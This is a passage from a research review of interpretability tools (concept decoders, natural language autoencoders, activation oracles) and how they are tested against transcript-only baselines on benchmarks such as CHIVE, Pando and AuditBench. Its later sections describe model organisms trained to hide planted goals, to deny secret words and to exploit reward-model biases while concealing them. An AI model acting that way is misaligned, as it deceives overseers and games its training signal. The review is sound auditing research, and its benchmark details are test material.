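The third step holds only if the task can't be solved another way. Without the patched activation, the Qwen explainer still got most of its answers right using the text and its own knowledge. The fourth step requires that the descriptions people read match what the decoder gets from the concepts.

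### Predicting well for the wrong reason

In one example from *Predictive Concept Decoders*, the target model had been told that the user had a "male-pattern" genetic predisposition. Two of the relevant concepts were described as the names "Jeff" and "Luis", which had nothing to do with the conversation. The decoder may have learned to treat both concepts as signs of a man, but a person who trusted the descriptions would look for people with those names.

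A description can also be so broad that it seems to confirm almost anything. When Llama refused 50 harmful requests, it usually said it was concerned about the user's safety. The researchers asked the decoder whether the assistant was more concerned about the user or itself, and about half of the decoder's answers mentioned legal liability. In 48 of the 50 cases, one of the most active concepts had a description that mentioned legal or formal contexts. But that description also covers full stops and references to future events, so the concept may be active for many harmless requests. The researchers don't claim to have shown why Llama refuses.

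Their evidence is better for Llama's frequent mistake of answering that 9.11 is greater than 9.9. The decoder mentioned times and dates in about 30% of its answers, and date-related concepts were active over 90% of the time. Earlier work had found that suppressing date-related neurons corrected the mistake, so dates do contribute to it.

Even when descriptions are accurate, a decoder can predict behavior from something that doesn't cause it. Suppose the target model recommends a taxi whenever a flight leaves before the first train, and most users with early flights in the training data also mention heavy luggage. An encoder could pass on only "luggage", and the decoder would usually predict the taxi correctly, but it would fail for a user with an early flight and no luggage.

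#### How much fits through the bottleneck

The limit of 16 concepts is meant to force the encoder to select what matters, but it still lets a lot of information through. There are about 2¹⁹⁶ ways to choose 16 concepts from 32,768, so the choice alone can carry up to 196 bits per token position. Identifying one of the roughly 128,000 tokens in Llama's vocabulary takes 17 bits, so the concepts at one position could in principle encode 11 tokens of the input. The decoder also receives the strength of each concept, which can carry further information. A simple linear encoder can't use all of this capacity, but the limit doesn't rule out text inversion.

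Research on an older design shows how this can go wrong. A concept bottleneck model is a classifier that first predicts a set of named concepts, such as "young", and then predicts its final answer from them. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) gives an example in which a model encodes the name of a basketball team in the concept "young", because this helps it to classify people as male. The final answers are no less accurate, so the problem is hard to notice. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) defines it precisely. A concept leaks information about the task if

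I(Ĉ; Y) > I(C; Y)

where C is the true value of the concept, Ĉ is the value that the model computes, Y is the correct final answer, and I measures how much one quantity reveals about another. For Predictive Concept Decoders, nobody knows C, because people describe the concepts only after training.

*There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) describes a partial remedy, which is to pass on only whether each concept is present and drop its strength. This would be easy to try with a Predictive Concept Decoder. It would stop the decoder from using information hidden in the strengths, but "Jeff" could still stand for "man".

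#### Held-out behaviors

Testing an explainer on behaviors that were not in its training data can reveal whether it relies on accidental regularities, but it is hard to decide how different the new behaviors should be. Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, trained models to write reasoning that helps a simulator predict their answers to changed questions. Many of the questions contained a cue, such as a claim that a Stanford professor favors one answer, and the simulator had to predict the model's answer with the cue removed.

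The training worked well on new cues similar to the training cues. Hase and Potts measured success by the geometric mean of two rates: how often the simulator detected a cue's influence and how often it correctly found none. For Qwen3-235B, this rose from 34% to 72% on cues that favored an answer, but only from 53% to 57% on cues that argued against one. Training on cues also didn't transfer to ordinary variations of a question. If the tests had included only new cues that favored an answer, the models' ability to explain themselves would have seemed much more general than it was.

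Gender and age are new attributes for a Predictive Concept Decoder, but questions about them have the same format as the training questions. Jailbreaks and injected concepts are more demanding tests because their questions differ from the training questions in both content and format.

#### A fresh simulator

The most direct check on the descriptions is to replace the decoder with a simulator that wasn't trained with the encoder and whose only information about the activations is the descriptions of the active concepts. If the original decoder answered the same questions much better, it would probably be using information that the descriptions leave out. *Predictive Concept Decoders* doesn't report this comparison for its behavior questions. Its closest result comes from the injected concepts, where a judge model checked whether the descriptions of the 16 best-matching concepts were relevant.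 Both the encoder and a sparse autoencoder reliably produced at least one related description, but the autoencoder produced more that were directly relevant. The autoencoder's concepts, which were trained for reconstruction, were therefore more informative to a reader, even though the decoder did better with the encoder's concepts, which were trained for prediction.

A fresh simulator can fail by ignoring the descriptions. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (Poché, Jourdan and colleagues, 2026) extended the *ConSim* experiments, in which a simulator uses concepts to predict a text classifier's output. Explanations slightly improved the predictions of three of the four simulators tested and made the fourth's worse. One method described the concept for "dentist" with words such as "Ph.D." and "Professor", and another used "Dentistry" and "teeth", yet both averaged 0.712 on the set of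 professions that included dentists. The simulators probably recognized dentists from the biographies alone, as in the original experiments.

The remedy in *ConSim*, hiding the class names, favors explanations that leak those names. Poché and colleagues added a baseline whose "concepts" were just the class names. It beat every real method, although it contained no information about the classifier. They recommend including such a baseline in every test with hidden names, and using more cases where the classifier is wrong.

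The simulator's ability also matters. Models that Karvonen and colleagues trained on CHIVE data gave explanations that helped weak simulators but misled strong ones. If the description contained the word "luggage", a fresh simulator could predict the taxi as well as the decoder could, and for the same wrong reason.

### When training changes the target

A Predictive Concept Decoder leaves the target model unchanged, but when a model learns to explain itself, training can improve the score by making the model's behavior easier to predict. Pres, Ruis and colleagues (2026) did this deliberately in *Self-CTRL*. They had Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct write rules about which requests it refuses, then trained it either to write rules that match its behavior or to behave as its rules say. Training the rules raised an outside model's success at predicting refusals from 36% to 92%. Training the behavior cut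 the rate of harmful answers on a safety test from 15.0% to 0.5%.

Both results are useful, but only the first improves the explanation. The second can also happen by accident. On two of the datasets that Hase and Potts used, their simulator became more accurate after training, but so did a simulator that never saw the model's reasoning. The model's answers had become more consistent, and its reasoning was no more informative. An auditor who wants to learn about an existing model should therefore keep it fixed, or at least check that its behavior hasn't changed.

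### Prediction and reconstruction as objectives

Training an explainer to predict behavior rewards it for information that helps answer the training questions, even if that information accounts for only a small part of the activation, and lets it ignore everything else. For example, an explainer trained on questions about user attributes is not rewarded for mentioning a hidden goal unless the goal affects those answers. Training it to reconstruct the activation favors information that accounts for most of the activation, but gives at least some credit for any information that changes it.

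The two-part activation from earlier shows what a combined objective might do. Part *a* accounts for 99% of the variance, and the model refuses whenever part *b* is positive. Suppose that a verbalizer has room for only one statement, and that its reward is

reward = FVE − λ · (log loss in predicting refusal)

The number λ sets the weight of prediction. Stating the exact value of *a* leaves the simulator to guess, which gives a log loss of 0.693. Stating the sign of *b* brings the log loss to 0:

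| Statement | Reward |
|---|---|
| Exact value of *a* | 0.990 − 0.693λ |
| Sign of *b* | 0.006 |

Stating the sign of *b* gives the verbalizer a higher reward only if λ is above about 1.42. Below that, adding the prediction term changes nothing. If the text has room for both statements, any positive λ adds to the reward for getting the sign right, while the reconstruction term keeps *a* in the text for questions nobody has thought of yet.

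The choice of λ would depend on the behaviors in the training set, and combining the two objectives could keep the faults of both. If the simulator were trained together with the verbalizer, the two could develop a private code, as Dingeto's toy models did. Keeping the simulator fixed would make this harder. Training on the results of interventions, as Li and colleagues did, would also give the verbalizer some credit for identifying causes, which neither term of the formula does.

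Researchers can also train on the objectives one after the other. *Universal Activation Verbalizer* first trains only its adapter, on reconstructing activations, and then trains the adapter and the verbalizer together on questions and answers. This avoids choosing λ, but the second stage has no reconstruction term to stop the verbalizer from dropping information that the questions don't cover.

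## Comparing explanations with the transcript alone

An investigator who wants to know why a model did something odd can nearly always read the conversation, which takes little effort and often suggests the cause. A verbalization is therefore useful only if it adds something to the transcript. The transcript-only baseline tests whether it does by comparing two simulators that try to predict the same behavior. One sees only the target model's input and visible output, and the other also sees verbalizations. Most case studies in Anthropic's system cards, its safety reports on new models, lack this comparison, as Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge.

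The two simulators need equal resources. Suppose the one with verbalizations takes five more turns to think before predicting whether the target model would recommend a taxi for a noon flight. If it does better, the extra thinking may be the reason. Both simulators should use the same model and the same labelled examples, and researchers should put equal effort into both prompts. Neither simulator should be able to run the target model on edited prompts.

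### How CHIVE finds behaviors and tests their causes

CHIVE (Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits) is the pipeline that found Gemma-3-27B's mistake about the function with parameters named "max" and "min". Karvonen and colleagues published it in August 2026. It has four steps:

1. The target model answers each of 4,714 prompts 30 times. About 91% of the prompts come from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, and the rest involve tools or system prompts.
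2. Claude Opus 4.6 reads the responses and flags unexpected behavior that occurs in at least 30% of them. It also writes a yes/no question that detects the behavior in a single response.
3. An Opus agent edits the prompt and collects 30 new responses, and another model applies the same yes/no question to each. The agent usually runs 10 to 15 such experiments, some of them meant to rule out competing causes.
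4. A judge model scores how well the experiments support the agent's explanation, and the pipeline discards weakly supported ones.

In the "max" and "min" case, the agent also tested whether the surrounding code caused the mistake. It did not, because Gemma still got the range wrong about 93% of the time when given the function alone. When the agent renamed the parameters to "upper" and "lower", the error rate was still about 57%, which suggests that any names implying limits can mislead the model. An investigation like this costs about $1.90.

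Karvonen and colleagues base the correct answers on the measured results of the edits, because the agent's written explanation may be wrong or incomplete. From these results they take up to two true claims and two false ones per investigation. A model that doesn't know the result describes each edit, so the wording can't reveal the answer. This produced 4,433 claims for Gemma. The researchers cut these to 1,294 by removing claims with vague causes, edits whose effects didn't recur, and edits that changed several things at once, and by balancing true and false claims.

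### No uplift from three activation tools

The simulator, Claude Opus 4.8, reads the conversation and the claim and gives the probability that the claim is true. In three other versions of the test, it can also call a tool up to five times:

- With an activation oracle, it asks a question about the activations in a chosen part of the conversation.
- With an NLA, it gets verbalizations at up to 32 token positions per call.
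- With a sparse autoencoder, it gets descriptions of the 15 most active features at each of up to 32 positions.

Karvonen and colleagues repeated the test with two other simulators. The table gives the AUROC, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect:

| Information | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript only | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
| With activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
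| With NLA | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
| With sparse autoencoder | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |

No tool helped any simulator, and two tools made Gemini significantly worse. For Opus, the NLA lowered accuracy on true claims from 73% to 63% and raised it on false claims from 74% to 81%, so overall accuracy fell slightly from about 73%.

The result held for a second target model, Qwen3-8B, with and without written reasoning, and for the full set of 4,433 claims. Varying the limit from 2 to 10 calls, or from 16 to 64 positions per call, changed Opus's AUROC by at most 0.012. Claude Fable 5 also spent a night optimizing the prompts and settings for each tool, without success. The simulators with tools had more to read and more turns than the baseline, so a smaller budget can't explain why they did no better.

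### From a transcript to a wrong prediction

One of the claims concerns Twitch, a live video site. A user asked what kinds of goals streamers set but didn't name a channel. Gemma called the Get Channel Goals tool with the channel "xqc". That name appeared only once in the prompt, as the default value for a different tool. It is also the name of a famous streamer, so Gemma might have copied it or recalled it.

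The claim was that changing the default to "testchannel_abc123" would change how often Gemma chose "xqc". With only the transcript, the simulator identified where the name appeared and gave the claim a probability of 0.56. The NLA's text at the "xqc" tokens described generating examples of famous streamers and listed names such as Ninja. Given this text, the simulator attributed "xqc" to Gemma recalling a celebrity and lowered the probability to 0.32.

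When the researchers changed the default, Gemma stopped choosing "xqc", so the claim was true. The Brier score, for which lower is better, was (1 − 0.56)² ≈ 0.19 without the NLA and (1 − 0.32)² ≈ 0.46 with it. The NLA's text may have described the activation accurately, since Gemma could well represent xqc as a famous streamer, but it suggested the wrong cause for Gemma's choice.

In other cases the simulator drew conclusions from what the NLA left out. For example, Gemma had recommended MiniLM, a model that can't generate text, for building a chatbot. The simulator estimated the probability that Gemma would change its recommendation if the prompt said the chatbot must reply in natural language. The verbalizations never mentioned the difference between models that can generate text and models that can't, so the simulator inferred that the added requirement wouldn't matter and correctly lowered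 its estimate from 0.50 to 0.25.

The same reasoning failed for a tabloid headline about an actor who "Gave The Crew More Than Expected". Gemma wrote a script about secret charity, but no longer did so when "Crew" became "Fans". The verbalization at "Crew" mentioned only a 1960s television show, so the simulator wrongly lowered its probability from 0.34 to 0.20.

Inferences of this kind probably explain much of the change in accuracy. More than 80% of the changes the NLA made to Opus's yes/no predictions were toward "no effect". The verbalizations contained little other evidence the simulator could use. A judge model checked the verbalizations for 479 true claims and found only 3 cases (0.6%) where they explicitly stated that the edited feature causes the behavior. Checking the verbalization of every token in the transcript, instead of only the tokens the simulator had chosen, raised this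 to 1.2%.

Weaker clues appeared for 47% of true claims and 30% of false ones. On their own, they predicted the right answer with an AUROC of 0.60, compared with 0.77 for the transcript on the same claims. Adding them to the transcript-only prediction raised its AUROC by 0.001, so almost everything useful in the clues was already in the transcript.

### Guessing the cause without a tool

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend NLAs mainly for suggesting hypotheses, a use that CHIVE doesn't test. Karvonen and colleagues therefore revisited four of the NLA case studies, including the one in which Claude answered English prompts in Russian. That behavior was caused by training data that paired translated prompts with replies in the original language. The researchers described each behavior without its cause and asked Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4.5 for five guesses at the cause, repeating this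 ten times. For every behavior, both models named the published cause among their first three guesses in at least 6 of the 10 attempts.

Both models' training data ended before the case studies came out, so neither model could have memorized the answers. But the people who wrote the descriptions knew the causes, which may have made guessing easier. An NLA could still help by showing which of several guesses is right, though the CHIVE simulators gained nothing on a similar task. It could also help scan many transcripts for something unusual, which this experiment doesn't test.

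### Training models to predict the effects of edits

CHIVE's investigations can also serve as training data. After a model answers a prompt, Karvonen and colleagues show it a claim about an edit and train it to reply "Yes" or "No". They trained Qwen3-8B on about 37,000 claims from investigations by Claude Opus, and Qwen3.5-397B on about 40,000 claims from its investigations of itself. The larger model's improvement therefore can't be explained by learning from a stronger investigator.

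To see whether the training generalized, the researchers used hints, which they had not targeted in training. In one set, users described a personal conflict and gave their own view of who was at fault. The other set had exam questions with cues such as a professor's opinion. Each model had to say whether its answer would change without the hint. The accuracies below follow from the reported error rates on 150 cases where the answer changed and 150 where it didn't:

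| Target model | Hint | Before training | After training | Opus 4.8, transcript only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | User's opinion | 50% | 86.5% | 77.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | Exam cue | 50% | 65% | 82.5% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | User's opinion | 50% | 55.5% | 64.5% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | Exam cue | 59% | 72% | 79.5% |

Before training, the small model nearly always predicted that its answer would change, and the large one almost never did. The large model still rarely predicted a change after training, so its accuracy understates how well it ranked the cases. Both models also improved on new CHIVE claims, including claims from simulated safety scenarios unlike the training prompts. Their AUROC on these claims was within 0.03 of Opus 4.8's.

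A further experiment suggests that the trained models were not drawing on their own activations. Karvonen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B to predict each other's behavior as well as their own, using the same data about each target. For each target, the other model predicted just as well as the target itself. Li and colleagues had found an advantage for self-explanation with the same two models, but on a narrower task with planted hints.

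The training results therefore concern how well a model can learn to use a transcript. On the unfiltered claims, the trained models scored 0.015 and 0.033 AUROC higher than Opus. Opus wasn't trained on the target models' habits, so it isn't the strongest possible transcript-only baseline. A tool trained on CHIVE data should have to beat a transcript reader trained on the same data.

### Pando and the value of a model's own explanation

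An investigator can also ask the model to explain itself. If its explanation is accurate, a tool that reveals the same information adds nothing. In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) controlled for this by training 720 small models whose rules they knew.

Each model is a copy of Gemma-2-2B that decides whether to buy a car, whether to watch a film, or whether a request violates a policy. The input has ten fields, such as a car's price and color, and the model follows a decision tree that uses one to four of them. For example, a policy model might answer yes only if oversight is low, logging is off and the estimated risk is above 70. A third of the models learned to explain their rules faithfully, a third learned no explanation, and a third learned to cite a false rule based on other fields.

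GPT-5.1 then sees ten inputs with the model's decisions, sometimes with the output of one tool on those same ten inputs, and writes down a rule. GPT-4.1 applies the rule to 90 new inputs. Every method therefore has the same examples and the same simulators. The table gives the accuracy in percent, averaged over 240 models per column, with 90% intervals of about ±2 points except where noted:

| Information besides the ten examples | No explanation | Faithful explanation | Misleading explanation |
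|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 |
| Model's own explanation | 76.4 | 81.8 | 73.1 |
| Gradient | 77.9 | 75.8 | 77.6 |
| RelP | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.7 |
| Logit lens | 74.6 | 72.8 | 75.5 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 74.9 | 72.0 | 74.9 |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3 | 70.7 | 75.5 |

Asking the models to explain themselves worked at least as well as any internal method when their explanations were faithful. When explanations were missing or misleading, only the gradient and RelP (relevance patching) clearly helped. The gradient measures how much a tiny change to the words of a field would shift the model's preference between yes and no. RelP is a variant that modifies the backward calculation through the network.

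These methods were best at finding which fields mattered. For models without explanations, RelP raised the score for naming the right fields from 61.6 to 78.4 out of 100. Prediction improved less because the simulator also had to find the thresholds, such as a risk above 70. With three examples instead of ten, RelP's lead in accuracy grew to about 10 points for models with missing or misleading explanations.

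Part of the gain may come from how GPT-5.1 uses the examples. Zhong and colleagues also tried a simple program that samples decision trees, keeps those that fit the ten examples, and takes a vote. With no access to the model's internals, it scored 77.1% without explanations and 78.5% with misleading ones, close to the gradient and RelP. Its design relied on the fact that the rules were decision trees, which an investigator usually wouldn't know. Still, its scores show that the examples contained more information than GPT-5.1 extracted.

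Zhong and colleagues also derive a limit on what any tool can add. Let Y be the model's decision, X the new input, D the examples, V the model's explanation and W the tool's output. For the best possible predictors,

gain in accuracy ≤ √( ½ · I(Y; W | D, V, X) )

where I is the information, in nats, that W provides about Y beyond the other three. If I is 0.005, the tool can add at most 5 percentage points. If D and V already determine the decision, I is 0 and so is the gain. Denamganaï makes a similar point, that a monitor with both activations and the transcript can do better only on claims the transcript doesn't settle.

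A second analysis suggests why most of the internal methods failed. The researchers examined the importance scores each method gave to the fields in 80 car-buying models. After accounting for a field's name and value, whether the field was part of the rule explained a further 56% of the variation in RelP's scores and 19% in the gradient's, but at most about 2% for the other methods. The logit lens scores depended mostly on which field was being scored, so they reflected what was in the input rather than what the decision depended on.

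The verbalizations in CHIVE had a similar weakness, because they described the edited feature and the behavior but rarely connected them. Pando didn't test activation oracles or NLAs, and its models are small and follow artificial rules, so the comparison is only suggestive. The gradient also has an advantage over a verbalization because it estimates the effect of a small change to the input, which is close to the kind of experiment that Karvonen and colleagues didn't let their simulators run.

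### Misleading hints and attributes of the author

Bazzani and Mossing (November 2026) test the same ability with a hint in the prompt. Their version of the black-square test, described earlier, ends with a question where the square marks a wrong answer. Qwen3-8B answers it five times with the square and five times without. The hint influenced Qwen if it chooses the marked answer with the square but the right answer without it, and didn't if it gives the same wrong answer with and without the square. The test has 438 items of each type, matched for difficulty, and leaves out items where Qwen's answers were inconsistent.

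Claude Opus reads the NLA's verbalization of the activation at the last square and estimates the probability that the hint influenced Qwen. It also sees 48 other verbalizations with the correct answers, to learn which phrases are informative. Training beyond the first 100 rounds didn't raise the AUROC. Neither did using activations from more layers and earlier positions, although these improved several other scores. Since Opus didn't see the conversation, the result can't show whether the verbalizations would add any information to what the conversation already provides.

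Their other evaluation does compare verbalizations with text. Qwen3-8B had to identify the age group of a blog's author, the period in which a book was written, or the native language of someone writing in English. It received either the text or verbalizations of activations from four to eight random positions in the text. It answered each question with 32 wordings of the prompt, and was more accurate with the verbalizations for almost all of them.

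Bazzani and Mossing conclude that Qwen has knowledge it can't report when asked directly. This is plausible, because an author's native language helps to predict the next word, but chatbots get little training in guessing it. However, the comparison was unequal, because each position had eight verbalizations, so Qwen could combine many separate descriptions of the text. The verbalizer was also first trained on descriptions by Claude Sonnet 4.6, which may have taught it to comment on a text's style and period. To check this, researchers could train another copy of Qwen to write such descriptions directly from the text, and see whether they help as much as the verbalizations.

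Claude Opus 4.8 was much more accurate than Qwen when both had only the text, so an investigator with access to Opus would have less to learn from the verbalizations, even if they do reveal something that Qwen can't report. Age may be an exception, because Opus was much worse at inferring it than period or native language, but the scores for age also stopped improving early in the NLA's training.

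### Four explanations for the missing uplift

The simplest explanation is that the transcript already contains the answer. This accounts for the redundant clues in CHIVE but not the whole result, because the transcript-only simulator was wrong on more than a quarter of the claims. In the version with written reasoning, the tools also failed on the 933 claims where the baseline was unsure. Samuel Marks, a coauthor of the study, commented on a forum post about it, *Evaluating Explanations of LLM Behavior In The Wild with Counterfactual Experiments*. He said the test favors methods that use only inputs and outputs, because every behavior in it depends on something in the prompt that an investigator can edit. He had still thought the tools could plausibly help, and took the result as evidence against their reliability.

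The simulator may also misuse the verbalizations. Gemini clearly did, since it would have scored much higher by ignoring them. But misuse is unlikely to be the main problem for Opus, because using a statistical formula instead of Opus's judgment to add the verbalizations' clues to its prediction barely helped either.

A third possibility is that the activation has the information but the verbalizer leaves it out. Nothing in an NLA's training specifically rewards it for stating what causes a behavior, and the judge almost never found such a statement. *Catching rationalization in the act* (Mirtaheri and Belkin, 2026) provides some evidence that the information can be there. Mirtaheri and Belkin trained probes on activations from three open models that had answered questions with a hint but hadn't mentioned it in their reasoning. At the end of the reasoning, the probes could tell answers that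 the hint had changed from answers that merely agreed with it, and did so better than GPT-5-nano, which read the whole transcript.

That comparison was also uneven, since the probes were trained on thousands of labelled examples and GPT-5-nano is a small model with no training on the task. The probes may also have used a shortcut. An answer that a model would give anyway is probably right more often than one it adopts because of a hint, so a probe could succeed partly by detecting which answers are right. Bazzani and Mossing's items would be a better test because all the answers are wrong.

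Finally, the activation may not contain the information. An activation represents the model's state on one input, while the effect of an edit depends on how the weights would process the edited input. When Gemma fills in "xqc", it may have no representation of what it would do with a different default. The flat scores on the hint test are consistent with this, but we would also expect them if the NLA's training didn't reward reporting the information.

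On the current evidence, redundancy with the transcript and omission by the verbalizer probably explain most of the CHIVE result. Whether better verbalizers could fix it depends on what the activations contain, which nobody has tested on these claims. One experiment could separate the four explanations. Researchers would train the same model to judge CHIVE claims from the transcript alone, from the transcript with activations, and from the transcript with verbalizations. Each version would have the same number of examples and be tested on conversations it hadn't seen. An untrained simulator would also judge the claims with and without verbalizations. The explanations predict different results:

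| Explanation | Trained on transcript alone | Gain from activations | Gain from verbalizations, trained | Gain from verbalizations, untrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript settles the question | Few errors | None | None | Little or none |
| Activation lacks the information | Many errors | None | None | None |
| Verbalizer omits it | Many errors | Yes | None | None |
| Simulator misuses it | Many errors | Yes | Yes | None |

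If access to the activations didn't improve the trained model's predictions, the model might have failed to learn how to read them. The researchers could check this by adding models with planted rules, like those in Pando, and first finding a rule that a probe can detect in the activations. If the trained model could use that rule but still predicted no better on ordinary CHIVE claims, the activations probably lack the information. The researchers would also need to run each edit twice, because some effects don't recur and no simulator could predict those reliably. When Karvonen and colleagues reran their edits, about 90% of the results replicated.

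## Finding hidden goals in models trained to have them

To check whether a report about a model's hidden goal is right, researchers need to know the goal, so they train a model to have a known goal, secret or flaw. They call the result a model organism, by analogy with the mice and fruit flies that biologists study. An investigator who doesn't know what they planted then tries to find it. Some questions, such as whether a model suspects that it is being tested, have no known answer to check against. The injected concepts in the tests of Predictive Concept Decoders were known, but each was a vector added to one prompt, whereas a model organism's goal is trained into its weights.

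### Planting a goal and grading the report

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, built 56 model organisms with 14 different hidden behaviors, such as flattering every user or favoring Russia's interests in policy discussions. Their procedure has five steps:

1. **Train.** The researchers fine-tune Llama 3.3 70B either on conversations that demonstrate the behavior or on 40,000 documents that describe it.
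2. **Verify.** They try each organism on 50 scenarios meant to bring the behavior out, and a judge model scores the replies. Every organism showed its behavior more strongly than the original Llama.
3. **Conceal.** Many organisms confessed when asked, so the researchers trained them to answer such prompts without revealing anything. For half of the organisms, they used a stronger method that also penalized confessions.
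4. **Investigate.** An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, which doesn't know the behavior, chats with the organism. In most versions of the test it also has one extra tool.
5. **Grade.** The agent submits ten guesses, and a judge model decides whether any of them describes the planted behavior.

Without step 2, a tool could fail because the model had no hidden goal to find. The tool could also look useless without step 3, because the agent could learn the goal just by asking the model.

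With chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best tool, which doesn't use activations, raised this to 58.0%. It has another model write many text openings for the organism to continue. Activation oracles helped with 8 of the 14 behaviors. On organisms that had learned from documents and had weaker concealment training, the five tools that use activations raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on average. On organisms with stronger concealment training, these tools lowered it by more than three percentage points.

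Since one right guess in ten was enough, these rates don't show how often the agent would have known which guess to act on.

### The audit of the reward-bias model

During training, a language model often gets feedback from a reward model, a second model that scores its replies. Reward models have flaws, which a language model can learn to exploit. In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues introduced a model organism with this tendency. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested their NLA on a version based on Claude Haiku 3.5.

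The organism's training had two stages. The first included documents about an invented University of Oxford paper, which lists 52 preferences that all reward models supposedly share. These range from harmless ones, such as a preference for recipes that include chocolate, to dangerous ones, such as an aversion to telling users to see a doctor. The second stage taught the model to act on 47 of these preferences and conceal that it was doing so. The model learned about the other five only from the documents.

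The investigator was an agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6, which the researchers chose because it had no knowledge of the original experiment. It had to find the root cause of the model's behavior and as many individual habits as possible. Versions of the agent had different combinations of tools, including conversation with the model, an NLA, a sparse autoencoder and a search of the training data. The researchers had trained the NLA and the autoencoder only on generic text, without the Oxford documents.

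Claude Opus 4.6 graded the reports. To win, a report had to establish that the model knew of its biases as a documented phenomenon, not just list odd habits. It could do so by naming the Oxford study, finding the training documents, or citing internal evidence that the model represents its own habits as reward-model bias.

Agents with an NLA found the root cause without access to the training data, which earlier tools had not reliably allowed. In a typical success, the agent asked the model for a recipe, noticed chocolate in it, and applied the NLA to the reply. The verbalizations described the behavior as an instance of "known reward model biases" or something similar, most often at the token that opens the assistant's turn. The sparse autoencoder didn't help because it had features for single habits, such as chocolate in recipes, but none for reward-model bias itself.

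An NLA also raised the success rate of agents that could search all the training data. It made no difference when agents could search only the first-stage data, because they found the Oxford documents almost immediately by searching for "reward model". The NLA mainly helped agents connect a habit they had already seen to its cause. It did not help them find significantly more of the individual habits in any version.

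The result depended on the layer. The successful NLA used activations from just before the model's midpoint, where earlier work had located a feature for reward-model bias. Explanations from NLAs for a layer two thirds of the way through the model mentioned many specific biases but not reward models. Someone auditing an unfamiliar model would have no earlier work to suggest which layer to use.

The verbalizer also had an advantage because it began as a copy of the audited model. Its weights held whatever that model had learned from the Oxford documents, so its statements about reward models could have come from those weights instead of from the activation. Denamganaï acknowledges a similar problem in his own experiment, where the verbalizer and the monitored model share a base model and therefore its assumptions.

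Either source is useful to an auditor who wants to know what the model has learned, since both sets of weights went through the same training. But if the information came from the verbalizer's weights, it isn't evidence that the model was thinking about reward models when it wrote the recipe. The swapped-activation control described earlier would help identify the source. If the text still mentioned the Oxford study when the activations came from an ordinary Claude Haiku 3.5, that detail must have come from the verbalizer.

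The grading rule has a related weakness. The researchers added a clause that credits evidence from inside the model, because an earlier version of the grader undervalued it. An agent can therefore win by quoting NLA output that describes a habit as a known reward-model bias. That description is true here, but in an audit of an ordinary model it might be a confabulation, and an agent that followed this rule would have no reason to check.

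### Secret words

The secret-word tests described earlier, based on the game Taboo, avoid the problem of inherited knowledge because the verbalizer comes from the original model, not the copy with the secret.

Karvonen and colleagues' oracle named the word in 21% of cases when it used activations from the whole prompt. It did noticeably better with a single activation, from the token that opens the assistant's turn. For an oracle trained only on Pan and colleagues' questions, switching to that single activation raised accuracy from 4.4% to 21.6%. Activations from the middle of the network also worked better than those from three quarters of the way through. Researchers can find out which activations work best by trial and error only if they already know the secret.

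Karvonen and colleagues tested two other kinds of secret. Some models had learned to treat every user as a man, or every user as a woman, and to deny knowing the user's gender. The oracle named the gender correctly 97% of the time. Other models followed an encoded instruction in the prompt without revealing it. The oracle was right about these 59% of the time, compared with 52% for the best earlier interpretability method. Both did worse than simply prompting the model to complete a user's message that begins with words such as "The secret is".

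NLAs also reveal models' secret words. Across the twelve models in *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders*, the verbalizations included each model's own secret word at 14% to 27% of token positions, and another model's word at no more than 2.8%.

Bazzani and Mossing found that the word appears far more often at the start of the assistant's turn than anywhere else. Averaging the activations over a longer stretch of text, which would reduce the work of checking long transcripts, made the word harder to recover. For six of the words, their NLA did better with activations from an earlier layer than from layer 24, the layer it was trained on.

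### Verbalizing what fine-tuning changed

An auditor who has both the fine-tuned model and the original can run them on the same prompt and subtract one activation from the other:

Δ = h(fine-tuned) − h(original)

Both vectors come from the same layer and token position, so subtracting one from the other cancels much of what they carry about the prompt and leaves mostly the effect of fine-tuning. In October 2026, *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* reported tests in which an existing NLA received Δ in place of an ordinary activation. The tests used four base models, each with 20 copies that hid different words, and prompts unrelated to the game.

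The NLAs produced the secret word for most copies. They worked best at positions before the user's message, in the formatting tokens and the system prompt. An activation depends only on its own token and the tokens before it, so Δ at these positions is the same whatever the user asks. An auditor could therefore find the word before the model had written anything. A few hits were meaningless because the NLAs also produced "book", and less often "song", for copies with other secret words.

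Further training on such differences helped the NLA for Qwen2.5-7B much more than the one for Gemma-3-12B. The researchers rewarded each NLA for naming the secret words of six copies, then tested it on seven copies with different words. The average rate at which verbalizations mentioned the right word rose from 9.2% to 35.8% for Qwen, while mentions of other copies' words mostly stayed below 2%. For Gemma, the rate rose only from 5.9% to 10.0%. However, the Qwen verbalizations mentioned concealment less often than before.

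A harder test used three copies of Qwen2.5-7B that had learned to give bad medical advice, risky financial advice or dangerous advice about extreme sports. Such training can make a model behave badly on unrelated topics as well, which researchers call emergent misalignment. An agent received the output of one method and guessed what the copy had learned. These are the average grades on a scale from 1 to 5:

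| Information for the agent | Average grade |
|---|---|
| Activation difference lens | 3.55 |
| Activation oracle | 3.18 |
| NLA | 2.67 |
| Up to five prompts to each model, no activations | 1.80 |

*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas et al., 2025) introduced the method in the first row, which needs no trained verbalizer. The method averages the activation differences over many texts and uses Patchscopes to translate the average into likely words. It also adds the average to the model's activations to see what the model writes. The NLA did worse partly because its text usually opened by naming a genre, such as a blog-style article, and mentioned the financial advice only in passing, so the agent took the genre to be the main finding.

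### From the name of a goal to its consequences

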